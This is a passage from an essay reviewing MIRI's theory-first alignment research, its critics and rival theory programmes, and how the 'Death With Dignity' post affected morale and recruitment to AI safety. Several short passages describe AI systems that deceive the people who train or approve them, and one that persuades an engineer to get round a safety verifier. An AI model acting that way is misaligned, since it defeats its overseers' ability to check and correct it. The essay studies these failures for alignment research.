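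Leopold Aschenbrenner was blunter in 2023. He was "really, really skeptical" that abstract work on decision theory would be enough, and thought nobody could solve alignment without working on real machine-learning systems. But he criticized other alignment research almost as harshly. He accused Christiano's new group of trying "galaxy-brained math proofs". He compared interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, to doing particle physics to make a nuclear reactor safe two hours before someone turns it on.

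Aschenbrenner was nevertheless optimistic. He thought the field's lack of progress was almost no evidence that alignment was intractable, because the field had perhaps 300 researchers, compared with 100,000 in machine learning. The same effort would not have been enough to build GPT-4. That seems right, but by the same reasoning, MIRI's handful of theorists were too few to show that theory doesn't work.

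The critics' best argument is that people made deep learning work mostly by trial and error, and will probably make it safe the same way. This argument depends little on MIRI's record.

### Kosoy on what experiments need

Vanessa Kosoy, the infra-Bayesianism researcher, is probably the best defender of theory-first research because she is also one of MIRI's sharper critics. Will Petillo, who interviewed her for a series on alignment, contrasted her work from first principles with the "move fast and break things" approach of the leading AI companies. She was working independently at the time, with some funding from MIRI.

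In her 2023 review of the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Kosoy agreed that experiments can be valuable, but argued that they are especially valuable to people who have a solid theory for interpreting the results and extending them to new cases. Even if a safety method works on a hundred different models, researchers need to know why it works to judge whether it will also work on a far more capable one.

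She thought researchers were mostly in the second position, because nobody understands well enough how neural networks behave on inputs they weren't trained on. Some networks memorise their training examples and then, long afterwards, suddenly begin to get new examples right, which researchers call grokking. A change to a picture that no person would notice can make a network misidentify the object in it. When alignment researchers reason informally about what a network will learn, they tend to imagine something like Solomonoff induction, the ideal method that favours simple explanations. Kosoy pointed out that this doesn't explain either effect.

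However, Kosoy thought much of MIRI's theory was of the wrong kind, because it treated reasoning as a search for formal proofs. In a formal proof, anyone can check each line separately by fixed rules. Kosoy thinks general reasoning instead involves trying things, building models to explain what happened, and using the models to decide what to do or think about next. Even someone reading an ordinary mathematical proof relies on a model, learned through practice, of the half-formal language mathematicians use. Readers of a complicated argument on an unfamiliar subject may have to learn a new language of this sort, which they can't do from one small piece of the argument.

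She accused Christiano of the same mistake. He hoped to keep a powerful AI honest by dividing a large task into small steps and having a different person check each one. An AI has fewer ways to mislead people who see only a little information. But if reasoning can't be split into separate steps as a proof can, nobody can divide the task this way. Kosoy's explanation therefore predicts trouble both for MIRI and for a leading proposal from the prosaic side.

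It fits some of MIRI's work better than the rest. It fits the research on trusting a successor, where Gödel's theorem causes trouble because the agent will accept only proofs. It also fits the 2017 directions, to the extent that MIRI was relying on Haskell and type theory, in which a program that compiles can amount to a proof. But it doesn't fit logical induction very well, because there proofs only supply the data from which the prices are learned. Logical induction was MIRI's most successful theory and the closest to what Kosoy recommends, which gives her view some support, though it is a single example.

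### Were there enough people?

The reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy who thought only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches used an example from physics to show how a hard problem can look impossible when everyone in a field shares the same wrong concept. In the late nineteenth century, physicists were so sure of absolute rest that they spent decades looking for the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the ideas of special relativity before Einstein, but never took the last step, even after he published, because they were too attached to the usual notions of space and time.

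The reader also argued that this sort of progress tends to be sudden. Outsiders see someone work on something odd for years, and then a paper appears and everyone understands. The reader therefore thought it possible that people would solve alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years. The reader also wanted more researchers with different starting assumptions.

The examples are rather selective. We remember Newton, Darwin and Einstein because they succeeded, and we have mostly forgotten the people who spent decades on strange ideas that came to nothing. Physicists also had measurements of light that were hard to explain with the ether theory. Alignment theorists have had much less evidence of this kind, which was Aaronson's point. But the basic argument is still good.

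Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, had said something similar in 2022. He wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of different approaches, so that much of the field could then move to whichever one worked. However, he thought nearly everyone working full time on alignment was making unrealistically optimistic assumptions, so their research would not help even if it succeeded. He would rather they worked on long shots that would really help if they succeeded. MIRI did support some people who disagreed with it, such as Kosoy.

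A lack of independent thinking isn't limited to theorists, either. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a summary of interviews with people in the field, lists it among the mistakes of the wider AI safety movement. The interviewer approached some of MIRI's staff but none were available, so the summary lacks the views of the people who might have disagreed most.

### "Back off and augment"

In her review, Kosoy grouped Yudkowsky with the researchers who want to solve problems on paper before they appear in real systems. He replied that this was wrong. He doesn't think solutions on paper will work, and he also doesn't think anyone can solve alignment by adjusting systems too weak to be dangerous and hoping their good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. His message to humanity, he wrote, was "back off and augment", not "back off and solve it with a clever theory". He thinks people should stop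 building more capable AI, make themselves more intelligent, and only then try again.

A reader asked how the augmented people would do it, if not with a clever theory or experiments on weak systems. Yudkowsky answered that they could do it however they liked, once they had stopped counting on things that sometimes fail. He said he had some guesses, but that any group that still needed his hints should wait and "augment harder". Another reader found this coy and not very helpful.

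MIRI reported a more practical argument from Soares for the same plan in a footnote to its 2024 strategy. If governments halt AI development until it is safe to continue, officials will eventually have to decide whether it is safe, which may be very hard. They could much more easily judge a project to enhance human intelligence, or to copy a human brain into a computer, because the risks are far lower and success is clearer. Smarter people could then provide many of the benefits humanity wants from aligned AGI in the near term.

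Yudkowsky's view amounts to a sixth explanation of MIRI's record, that the problem is too hard for people as they are now. If he is right, other theorists will fail, but so will experimenters, so his view is no reason to prefer one method to the other. It is also hard to test. If a theory group gets stuck, that fits his view, and if an experimental method works on every existing model, he can answer that these models aren't dangerous enough to count. He doubts that anybody can produce a theory that lets people predict how a much more capable system would behave, so such a theory would be better evidence against him.

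### Theory outside MIRI

Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a useful comparison to MIRI because Christiano knew MIRI's work well but had different ideas about AI. One of the main problems ARC works on is how to make an AI report what it knows, rather than just what people would believe. Suppose an AI that guards a museum can tell that a thief has hung a photograph in front of the camera, but the people watching the screen think the painting is safe. If they train the AI by rewarding answers they agree with, they will teach it to say the painting is safe.

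ARC later tried to formalize heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs but still give reasons for a conclusion. Suppose two safeguards each fail on one input in a thousand. If nobody knows of a connection between the failures, a researcher can multiply the two rates and estimate that both safeguards will fail on one input in a million. If someone then finds that the same inputs cause both to fail, the estimate has to go up. Researchers might be able to use such arguments to describe what a neural network will do when a full proof is out of reach.

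Kosoy was sceptical of this project because she thought it repeated MIRI's mistake about formal proof. She also wrote in 2023 that, as far as she knew, ARC had not produced a complete solution to its original problem, even by Christiano's own standards. ARC had worked on that problem in public, so secrecy can't have held it back. But two or three years is too short to tell whether the method is wrong or just slow.

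Kosoy would first try to build an AI that works out what its users want and pursues it, which Yudkowsky considers much too ambitious for a first attempt. He would start with an AI that does one limited job, such as putting a strawberry on a plate, without undesirable side effects. Kosoy suspects that this is harder than it sounds, because "undesirable side effects" is a very complex concept, while the goals of a given agent may have a much shorter mathematical definition.

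Under this plan, the AI first works out which programs the physical universe was running before anyone switched the AI on. It then picks out the programs that behave like agents, including those that people's brains run, infers their goals, and adopts the goals of its users. An AI trained on approval can do well by deceiving or even replacing the people who approve. An AI following this plan would gain nothing by doing so, because no later action can change which programs were running before it existed.

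The plan depends on exact definitions of when the universe is running a program and when a program is an agent. Kosoy derives these from a version of infra-Bayesianism, with some caveats. Yudkowsky objected that a very powerful system will consider options unlike anything in the data people gathered while it was weak, and that no measurement shows what people would want in those cases. Kosoy replied that a person's actions so far don't cover such cases, but that the program behind those actions gives the AI more information.

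Kosoy avoids what she sees as MIRI's main mistake because her theory is about learning rather than proof, but she has the same trouble getting feedback as MIRI did. Other mathematicians can check whether her claims follow from her definitions, though it is much harder to check whether a system built on those definitions would correctly identify humans and what they want.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of proposals from people with quite different backgrounds, including Yoshua Bengio and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In each proposal, a safety specification states what the AI must not do, a world model describes how its actions affect the world, and a verifier checks that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right. For example, the specification for an AI that runs a chemical plant might be that the pressure in a tank has less than a one in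 a million chance of exceeding some limit in a year. The model would describe the tank, the pumps and the valves, and the verifier would check the calculation of that probability.

This method needs no general theory of how an ideal agent reasons, and engineers already have to meet high safety standards for critical infrastructure. But Yudkowsky had already raised the obvious objection in 2021, when he asked Steve Omohundro, whose work is part of the same family, what such a proof would establish. If the world model includes the valves but leaves out the engineer whom the AI could persuade to open one, the verifier will approve a plan that relies on persuading the engineer. The method looks promising for a chemical plant, which people can model fairly completely, but much less promising for an AI that talks to the public.

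### A theory of the networks that exist

Other theorists start from existing neural networks. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compared AI to the steam engine. People built steam engines before they had a science of heat, and they needed that science to prevent disasters. Engineers could test the science on engines that were already running, whereas in Yudkowsky's rocket analogy the theory has to come before launch.

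Singular learning theory explains why a network may be simpler than you would expect from its number of parameters. Suppose a toy network has two parameters, a and b, and multiplies its input x by both, so its output is abx. If the right output is always zero, the network is correct whenever a = 0 or b = 0. These perfect solutions form a cross on a graph of a against b, whereas an ordinary statistical model would have a single point. In standard statistics, the complexity penalty for a model with d parameters is about (d/2) log n after n examples, or log n here. The cross reduces the true penalty to about half that.

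More generally, a region of possible solutions has a score of roughly

F = nL + λ log n

where L is the average error of the best solution in that region and λ measures its complexity. Learning favours the region with the lowest F. Suppose one solution has an error of 0.02 and a complexity of 5, and another has an error of 0.01 and a complexity of 20. With natural logarithms, the simple solution wins until there are about 14,000 examples. Beyond that, the more accurate one wins, and the network's behaviour may change abruptly even though the data grew smoothly.

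Abrupt changes of this kind are what worry people about alignment, and this formula predicts when to expect them. Strictly, it applies only to an ideal Bayesian learner, which gradient descent roughly resembles. But researchers can test how close the resemblance is by training a network, whereas nobody could run such a test on a Jupiter-sized diamond maximiser. Hoogland hopes to use the theory to understand what trained networks are doing and to choose training data that produces the behaviour people want.

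Some researchers outside alignment also want a general science of deep learning, which they call "learning mechanics". The AI company Imbue interviewed several who argue that there will be such a theory. *A Quickstart Guide to Learning Mechanics* (2025) describes the field's successes so far as "notable but few" and says that researchers haven't found most of the principles they are looking for.

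This is some of the best evidence on why MIRI's theoretical work was slow. Deep learning theorists publish openly, study real networks, and have written so much that newcomers don't know where to start. If they still have only a few successes, then MIRI's secrecy, small size and fondness for logic can't be the whole explanation. Theory about learning machines seems to be slow even under good conditions, which is a problem for anyone who needs a complete theory within a few years. But a few successes are more than the first explanation predicts, so the field's slow progress isn't a reason to think that theory never works.

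Theoretical research may also be getting faster. Aaronson guessed in 2022 that in perhaps five years he would be using AI to prove lemmas, the small supporting results in his papers. By 2026 AI systems were solving open problems in mathematics. Theorists who can already state their problems exactly should benefit most. Kosoy, for example, might ask an AI to prove that one of her definitions has the property she wants, or to find a counterexample. AI would help less with deconfusion, where people don't yet know what to ask. MIRI's leaders gave up on theory largely because it was too slow for the time they expected to have. That judgement looks less secure now than in 2020, although the same AI systems are also a reason to expect AGI sooner.

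### How much theory is worth paying for?

Theory also has to be compared with the alternatives, which have drawbacks too. According to *What just happened?*, a retrospective on the alignment field, a "pragmatic" style of alignment research helped the three leading AGI companies push hard towards AGI in the name of safety, until the distinction between alignment and capabilities research had lost most of its meaning. Hendrycks and Woodside had warned of roughly this danger. The companies might have advanced nearly as fast without the help, so it's hard to say how much harm it did. But unlike theoretical work that achieves nothing, successful experimental work may have made AI more dangerous.

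Hendrycks and Woodside thought the field should spread its effort over many approaches, as investors do, and they offered their own as an addition to the others. A commenter replied that the comparison was mistaken because investors accept a lower average return in exchange for less risk, while people trying to prevent extinction should choose whatever gives the best chance of preventing it. On that view, how to divide the effort depends on how much each approach gains from extra people.

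Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose ten researchers can all work on one approach or split equally between two, and all ten would give either approach a 20% chance of success. If five researchers would have a 15% chance, splitting gives a 28% chance that at least one approach works (assuming the two are independent), so they should split. But if five are too few to make much progress and have only a 5% chance, splitting gives less than 10%, and all ten should work together.

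Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for theory. A very small team at MIRI proved the logical induction results, which suggests that a few good people can achieve something. But connecting results like that to real AI systems may take far more people than MIRI ever had.

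## Did the setbacks and the 2022 post hurt morale and recruitment?

The alignment field didn't shrink after MIRI's failure, and by one count it nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025. But the "Death With Dignity" post upset some readers, and Yudkowsky's pessimism discouraged at least one leading researcher. Nobody knows how many people stayed away or chose other work because of his pessimism, which matters if alignment needs far more people than MIRI ever had.

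### How readers reacted

The top reply to the post opened with an expletive. Its writer refused to adopt dying with dignity as a goal, whatever the odds, because it felt like giving up. They needed to imagine an absurdly luxurious future to get through hard work, and didn't expect to fight nearly as hard for "dignity".

Another reader said the post had "literally brought me to tears" and wanted guidance on how to live with the idea that humanity is doomed. This reader guessed that the idea was badly hurting 10% to 40% of AI researchers, and thought that helping them would also make them more productive.

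A baffled LessWrong user asked why so many people had upvoted the post. One person answered that it had helped convince them that nobody had any idea what to do, so they had decided to try to solve alignment themselves. Another had the same experience and was reorganising their life. Others valued Yudkowsky's candour, including one who put the chance of success at about 30%. One commenter wanted to give him a hug and upvoted the post instead.

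Some recruiting even took place in the comments. A commenter asked a volunteer with some programming experience for five or six ways a conference on AI safety could do more harm than good. One answer was that a charismatic speaker might draw money away from better projects. The commenter liked the answers and encouraged the volunteer to start organising.

Some readers found the pessimism a relief. One compared it to falling out of an illusion and noticing the ground, which turned out to be a more joyful and creative place to be. Another imagined someone who has devoted their life to building a time machine and can't bear to admit that it won't work, but who could invent something possible, such as a flying car, once they did. Admitting failure and trying something else is good advice for most failing projects, but it's harder to follow if you think the failure will kill everyone.

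A climate activist with more practical experience of the problem said that members of their movement had become too depressed to act, and that the movement had responded with training and whole teams devoted to preventing burnout. The activist said this was working, and that people didn't need optimism to find the kind of hope that leads to action. If that is right, people can stay motivated despite a bleak forecast, but they may need help coping with it.

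Rob Bensinger thought the post and the top reply guarded against different mistakes. In his view, people who refuse to think about defeat may lose sight of reality, and people who aim to die with dignity may lose their motivation. He advised readers to try different attitudes and keep whichever worked for them, and said he wouldn't recommend Yudkowsky's attitude to everybody.

This seems sensible, but it means the overall effect depends on how many people there are of each kind, and a comment thread is a bad place to count them. The readers who felt worst may not have commented. The comments also don't show whether the people who said they would work on alignment went on to do it.

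One reader wrote that if Yudkowsky and MIRI considered this future the most likely, they did too, because MIRI's reasoning had always seemed so good. MIRI's setbacks could have discouraged people in the same way, since those who trusted MIRI but couldn't read its private research had to judge its progress mostly by how hopeful its leaders sounded.

### "Play to your outs"

Within about a week, Jeffrey Ladish, who studies how people could use AI for hacking, proposed a different attitude in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). The phrase comes from card games such as Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is something that could still let a losing player win. A player who is far behind and only tries to limit the damage almost always loses anyway, so it's better to work out which cards could still turn the game around and play as if one of them is coming.

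Ladish accepted, for the sake of argument, that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. He thought his strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's. The log odds rise whenever the probability rises, so someone who knows each plan's chance of success will rank the plans in the same order whether they think in terms of dignity or outs.

Ladish objected to how the phrase "death with dignity" affects people. When he searched the web for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their own lives. The phrase made him picture a patient who is calm but has stopped fighting, whereas a good Magic player who is losing stays careful and engaged until the game is over. Against Yudkowsky's advice, Ladish let himself be emotionally attached to a glorious future because thinking about it helped him get up in the morning, and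 he believed he could do so without fooling himself about the odds.

Several commenters thought the comparison with cards was dangerous, because Magic players know what is in their deck but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive. As an invented example, suppose you know of one route to survival, with a 1% chance, and routes that nobody has thought of add another 2%. A drastic plan would raise your route's chance to 1.5%, but it would also make enemies and cut the combined chance of the other routes to 1%. The plan would lower humanity's total chance from 3% to 2.5%, but it would look like a 50% improvement if you counted only the route you know.

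Ladish had anticipated some of this. He wrote that playing to your outs might mean spending most of your time looking for them, and that the idea was no excuse for violent or crazy plans, which rarely work. A critic replied that it's much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a few misguided readers could outweigh many sensible ones. Ladish answered that people attracted to such plans tend to carry them out badly, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. The example isn't very reassuring, since the cult still killed people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway.

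Another commenter worried that a hundred people without shared leadership, each pursuing whatever chance of success they thought remained, might well get in one another's way.

One commenter also defended Yudkowsky's framing on practical grounds. If every plan seems to have a 0% chance of success, you can't choose between plans by estimating their chances, but you may still be able to tell that one is more dignified than another, for instance because the people involved would notice if it was failing. The commenter said that this argument depends on people being better at detecting dignity than at estimating tiny probabilities. That is plausible when somebody is about to ignore an obvious warning, but less so when they are choosing between two serious research programmes.

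Ladish was more worried that too few people were trying to think of good plans at all. He had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher who said their motivation "had taken a hit" from Yudkowsky's constant talk of how every plan would fail. Ladish was fairly sure this effect was real, but not how large it was. This is the best evidence that Yudkowsky's pessimism hurt someone already doing the work, but it is second-hand and anonymous, and the researcher was complaining about a long habit of Yudkowsky's, not a single post.

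Ladish was very confident that "dying with dignity" was bad for him, but much less confident that his own slogan, "playing to your outs," should replace it in general.

### Burnout and its causes

People on LessWrong kept posting their own ways of facing doom. In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, the psychotherapist Igor Ivanov described problems he saw among his clients, which he wrote were "not just doomerism". In one disguised case, a woman doesn't know whether she has one year left or five, and she becomes more anxious when her therapist treats the fear as irrational. In another, a scientist at an AI company has made AI safety his whole identity, even getting a paperclip tattoo, and has nobody nearby to talk to about it.

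The most useful numbers come from a survey by the psychology researcher Spencer Greenberg's team, discussed in June 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. They worked on AI, other threats to humanity's survival, animal welfare and similar causes, and most were aged 25 to 45. Of those who answered, 68% had trouble switching off after work, 59% had some experience of burnout and 56% felt guilt. Some 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

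These people were clearly under strain, but that is weak evidence about the effect of MIRI's failure or the 2022 post. People who are struggling may be more likely to answer a survey about it. Some respondents worked on animal welfare and may never have read Yudkowsky. Four years had passed, during which AI had become far more capable, and the survey had no earlier round for comparison. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covered about 125 alignment researchers, but a single survey two years after the post can't show whether researchers had lost hope since 2021 either.

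Commenters on *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem seem…*, a 2026 post about Greenberg's survey, disagreed about the cause of the strain. One compared the results with studies of young academics. In Greenberg's survey, 29% reported hopelessness or depression, while a review of nine studies found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24% of PhD students. In a large survey of postdocs, who work on temporary contracts, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. The questions differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but people who worry about extinction don't seem much unhappier than young academics with insecure jobs.

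A second commenter disagreed, arguing that academics have bad pay and insecure jobs whereas AI safety is fairly well funded, so if AI safety workers are just as unhappy, the subject itself may be to blame. The first commenter answered that many jobs in AI safety are insecure too. Newcomers often go from one fellowship of a few months to another, then apply for a grant. One fellowship programme had followed up 18 people about five months after their funding extension ended. A third were doing independent research, and 17% were unemployed.

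This is a good answer, and it makes an ordinary cause at least as plausible as despair about alignment. The two can also make each other worse, for example when a researcher who expects AGI in five years has funding for only four months.

Another participant noted that people change careers and work hard on AI safety because they believe the stakes are enormous and too few people are helping, but that the same belief makes them anxious. This makes it hard to give a simple verdict on whether pessimism is harmful. Rodriguez (2026), who hosted the podcast, recalled a kind of high when she first became convinced of the danger, because she felt she had learned something important and could do something about it. Greenberg thought this was common, as people are attracted to special knowledge about the fate of the world. A frightening post could therefore bring in new people while wearing out some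 of those already working on AI safety.

By the summer of 2026, some people were asking whether the field looked after its recruits. In *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a resident at Constellation, a Berkeley office that many safety groups share, reported "a fair amount of burnout". The resident complained that funders and organisers thought hard about whom to bring into the field, but less about what happened to them afterwards.

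### MIRI's own recruits

MIRI had trouble hiring long before it announced any failure. By late 2018, it had gained only two of the ten researchers it wanted. Money was not the obstacle, because MIRI had received far more in donations than it expected in 2017 and had used some of the extra money to recruit more widely.

MIRI's retraining project for programmers, funded by Open Philanthropy, offered guidance and money for living costs so that people could leave their jobs and study AI safety full time for three to six months. For agent foundations, MIRI generally hired people it already knew from online forums, visits, a summer fellowship and local discussion groups called MIRIx.

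The research team had still grown a good deal by the end of 2019. Secrecy may have slowed this growth, but the failure of the 2017 research directions can't have, because MIRI had not yet announced it.

MIRI's size after the 2020 announcement is a poor measure of how attractive it was to recruits, because without a main project it needed fewer people. Thomas Kwa's small team began working at MIRI five months after "Death With Dignity", so not everyone stayed away after the post.

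That work didn't last. In a comment under *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, a staff member at MATS, a fellowship for new AI safety researchers, wished that Vivek Hebbar, Jeremy Gillen, Peter Barnett, James Lucassen and Kwa had continued their experimental work on agent foundations at MIRI.

Several people who left MIRI, or left its theoretical work, kept working on AI safety. Barnett moved to MIRI's governance team, Scott Garrabrant's group carried on independently, and Evan Hubinger was supervising MATS fellows by 2023. But these examples include only people whose names are public, so they can't show how many others gave up on alignment.

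### How many people joined the field

According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the equivalent of about 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022, of whom 300 did technical research. By 2025 there were about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work.

The analyst's 2022 forecast implied 484 technical researchers by 2025. The new count was 604, about 25% more. If many researchers had become discouraged, the field would probably have fallen short of the forecast. However, the new count covered more organisations than the old one, so some of the difference may come from better counting.

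A more serious weakness is that the analyst estimated only each organisation's present size, making an intuitive guess from its website, its staff's LinkedIn pages and its publications. The graph of growth over time assumes that each organisation has been that size since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers in every year from 2010. An organisation that had lost half its staff after April 2022 would appear always to have been small, so the graph couldn't show a loss of staff in 2022 at any organisation that survived.

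The founding dates are more informative. Nine of the listed technical groups were founded in 2021, 14 in 2022, ten in 2023 and 15 in 2024. Some of the 2022 groups will have started before the post appeared, and the list probably leaves out many that soon closed. Still, people evidently kept founding safety organisations while Yudkowsky was saying that humanity was almost certainly doomed.

The available figure for 2026 is much less precise. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. The field had grown quickly but was still tiny compared with the companies its researchers worried about.

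Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, are another measure of interest. MATS accepted 69 of 461 applicants for its fourth round, in the summer of 2023 (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023, *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*). MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* is the source of the later figures.

| MATS round | Applications |
|---|---|
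| Summer 2023 | 461 |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 |

The winter rounds drew fewer applicants, but each summer round drew more than the summer before. MATS may have counted applications differently in 2023, and it became larger and better known over these years. The figures also don't cover April 2022, because MATS only began accepting open applications that summer, when it admitted about a third of applicants.

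The quality of accepted applicants doesn't seem to have fallen. MATS (2026) found that mentors' average ratings of their fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four rounds. It also reported that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. But mentors only rate the people they supervise, so we can't tell from their ratings whether stronger candidates never applied.

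### Few newcomers do theory

MIRI's failure might have put people off theory but not off alignment. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 687 of the 2,203 applicants for the summer 2026 round (31%) were interested in the theory track, while 1,683 (76%) were interested in the empirical track, which is for research by experiment.

Applicants could choose as many tracks as they liked. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an applicant for the following round chose both theory and empirical work, and thought this was typical of people with technical interests. Only 520 applicants in the summer round didn't choose the empirical track, so at most 520 chose theory without it, and the true number was probably much lower. "Theory" is also a broad label, and someone who chose it might want to study the mathematics of neural networks and have no interest in agent foundations.

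Fewer people do theory than are willing to consider it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 604 people, of whom about 13, or roughly 2%, work at active groups classed as agent foundations, theoretical safety research or provably safe AI. That is too low, because some theorists are listed under other headings, such as those at Timaeus, which studies singular learning theory but is classed as interpretability. Independent researchers such as Garrabrant's group don't seem to be on the list. Even if the true number were five times as high, theory would employ only about a tenth of the technical field.

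MIRI accounts for much of the recent decline in agent foundations. According to the list, it had ten people in that category until 2024, while the three groups still active have eight in total. But two of those three groups started in 2022 and 2023, so MIRI's troubles didn't deter everyone from working in the area.

Newcomers' choices also depend on what established researchers offer to supervise. In the winter of 2023–24, 44% of research by MATS fellows was on interpretability, 18% on tests and demonstrations of what AI models can do, 17% on supervising and controlling them, and 21% on everything else. A MATS organiser later said that the programme's mentors had increasingly moved from theory to experiments. One applicant, who had no technical background and wanted time simply to think about intelligence, had found it very hard to get a mentor for this.

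Even mentors who want careful thought have trouble getting it. One pointed out that a fellow's career benefits most from a project others can quickly understand and judge, and that such a project is easier to produce in three months with an experiment than with a new theory. That mentor had started choosing people who would be happy to spend the whole time just thinking.

Employers also affect recruitment. When MATS asked its 2023–24 fellows which organisations interested them most, the top three were Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, all of which build large models and hire people who can experiment on them. A commenter complained that MATS chose both the mentors and the fellows, so it couldn't treat the fellows' interests as independent of its own choices. Another said funders had been favouring the kind of research these companies do.

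Language models had become good enough to study and companies were paying people to study them, which would have drawn people towards experiments even if MIRI had succeeded. MIRI's failure may have added to the effect by making theory look unpromising, but these figures don't include trainees' reasons for their choices.

### What the counts can't show

Two much larger events followed the post within eight months. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. ChatGPT made many people take advanced AI seriously for the first time. FTX's founder had been a major funder of AI safety, and the exchange's collapse took away money that would have paid for researchers. Rocket and colleagues reported that by the summer of 2023, MATS was limiting its places because it was short of funds.

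These events had opposite effects, and both probably affected far more careers than a post on LessWrong did. Some of the growth certainly had little to do with LessWrong. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 75 people at Britain's AI Security Institute and 50 at the European AI Office across its technical and non-technical lists. Governments set up both organizations after ChatGPT appeared. Such growth could hide a loss among Yudkowsky's readers.

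A rough calculation shows how easily a loss could go unnoticed. Suppose the post deterred one in ten of the people who would otherwise have joined between 2022 and 2025. The field grew by about 700, so without the post it would have grown by about 780. Losing 80 people would be serious for a field of this size, but the error in the count could be larger than that. A commenter who studied the analyst's past revisions suggested that the count of technical researchers might still be 50% to 100% too low, which would mean it left out at least 300 people. The post could equally have brought in 80 people without anyone being able to tell.

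One commenter on the post thought Yudkowsky was extremely good at capturing attention and terrible at getting people to do what he wanted. This fits what happened quite well. Many people started working on AI safety after 2022, and most did the kind of research Yudkowsky considers hopeless. Some may have come because of him, but they could also have come because of ChatGPT, and there is no count of how many had read him first.

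People who never joined are even harder to find. Another commenter described a brother who had decided to ignore the risks of AGI because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist and his community as something like a cult. The brother's examples were controversies from long before 2022. He had already made up his mind, though "Death With Dignity" might have confirmed his opinion.
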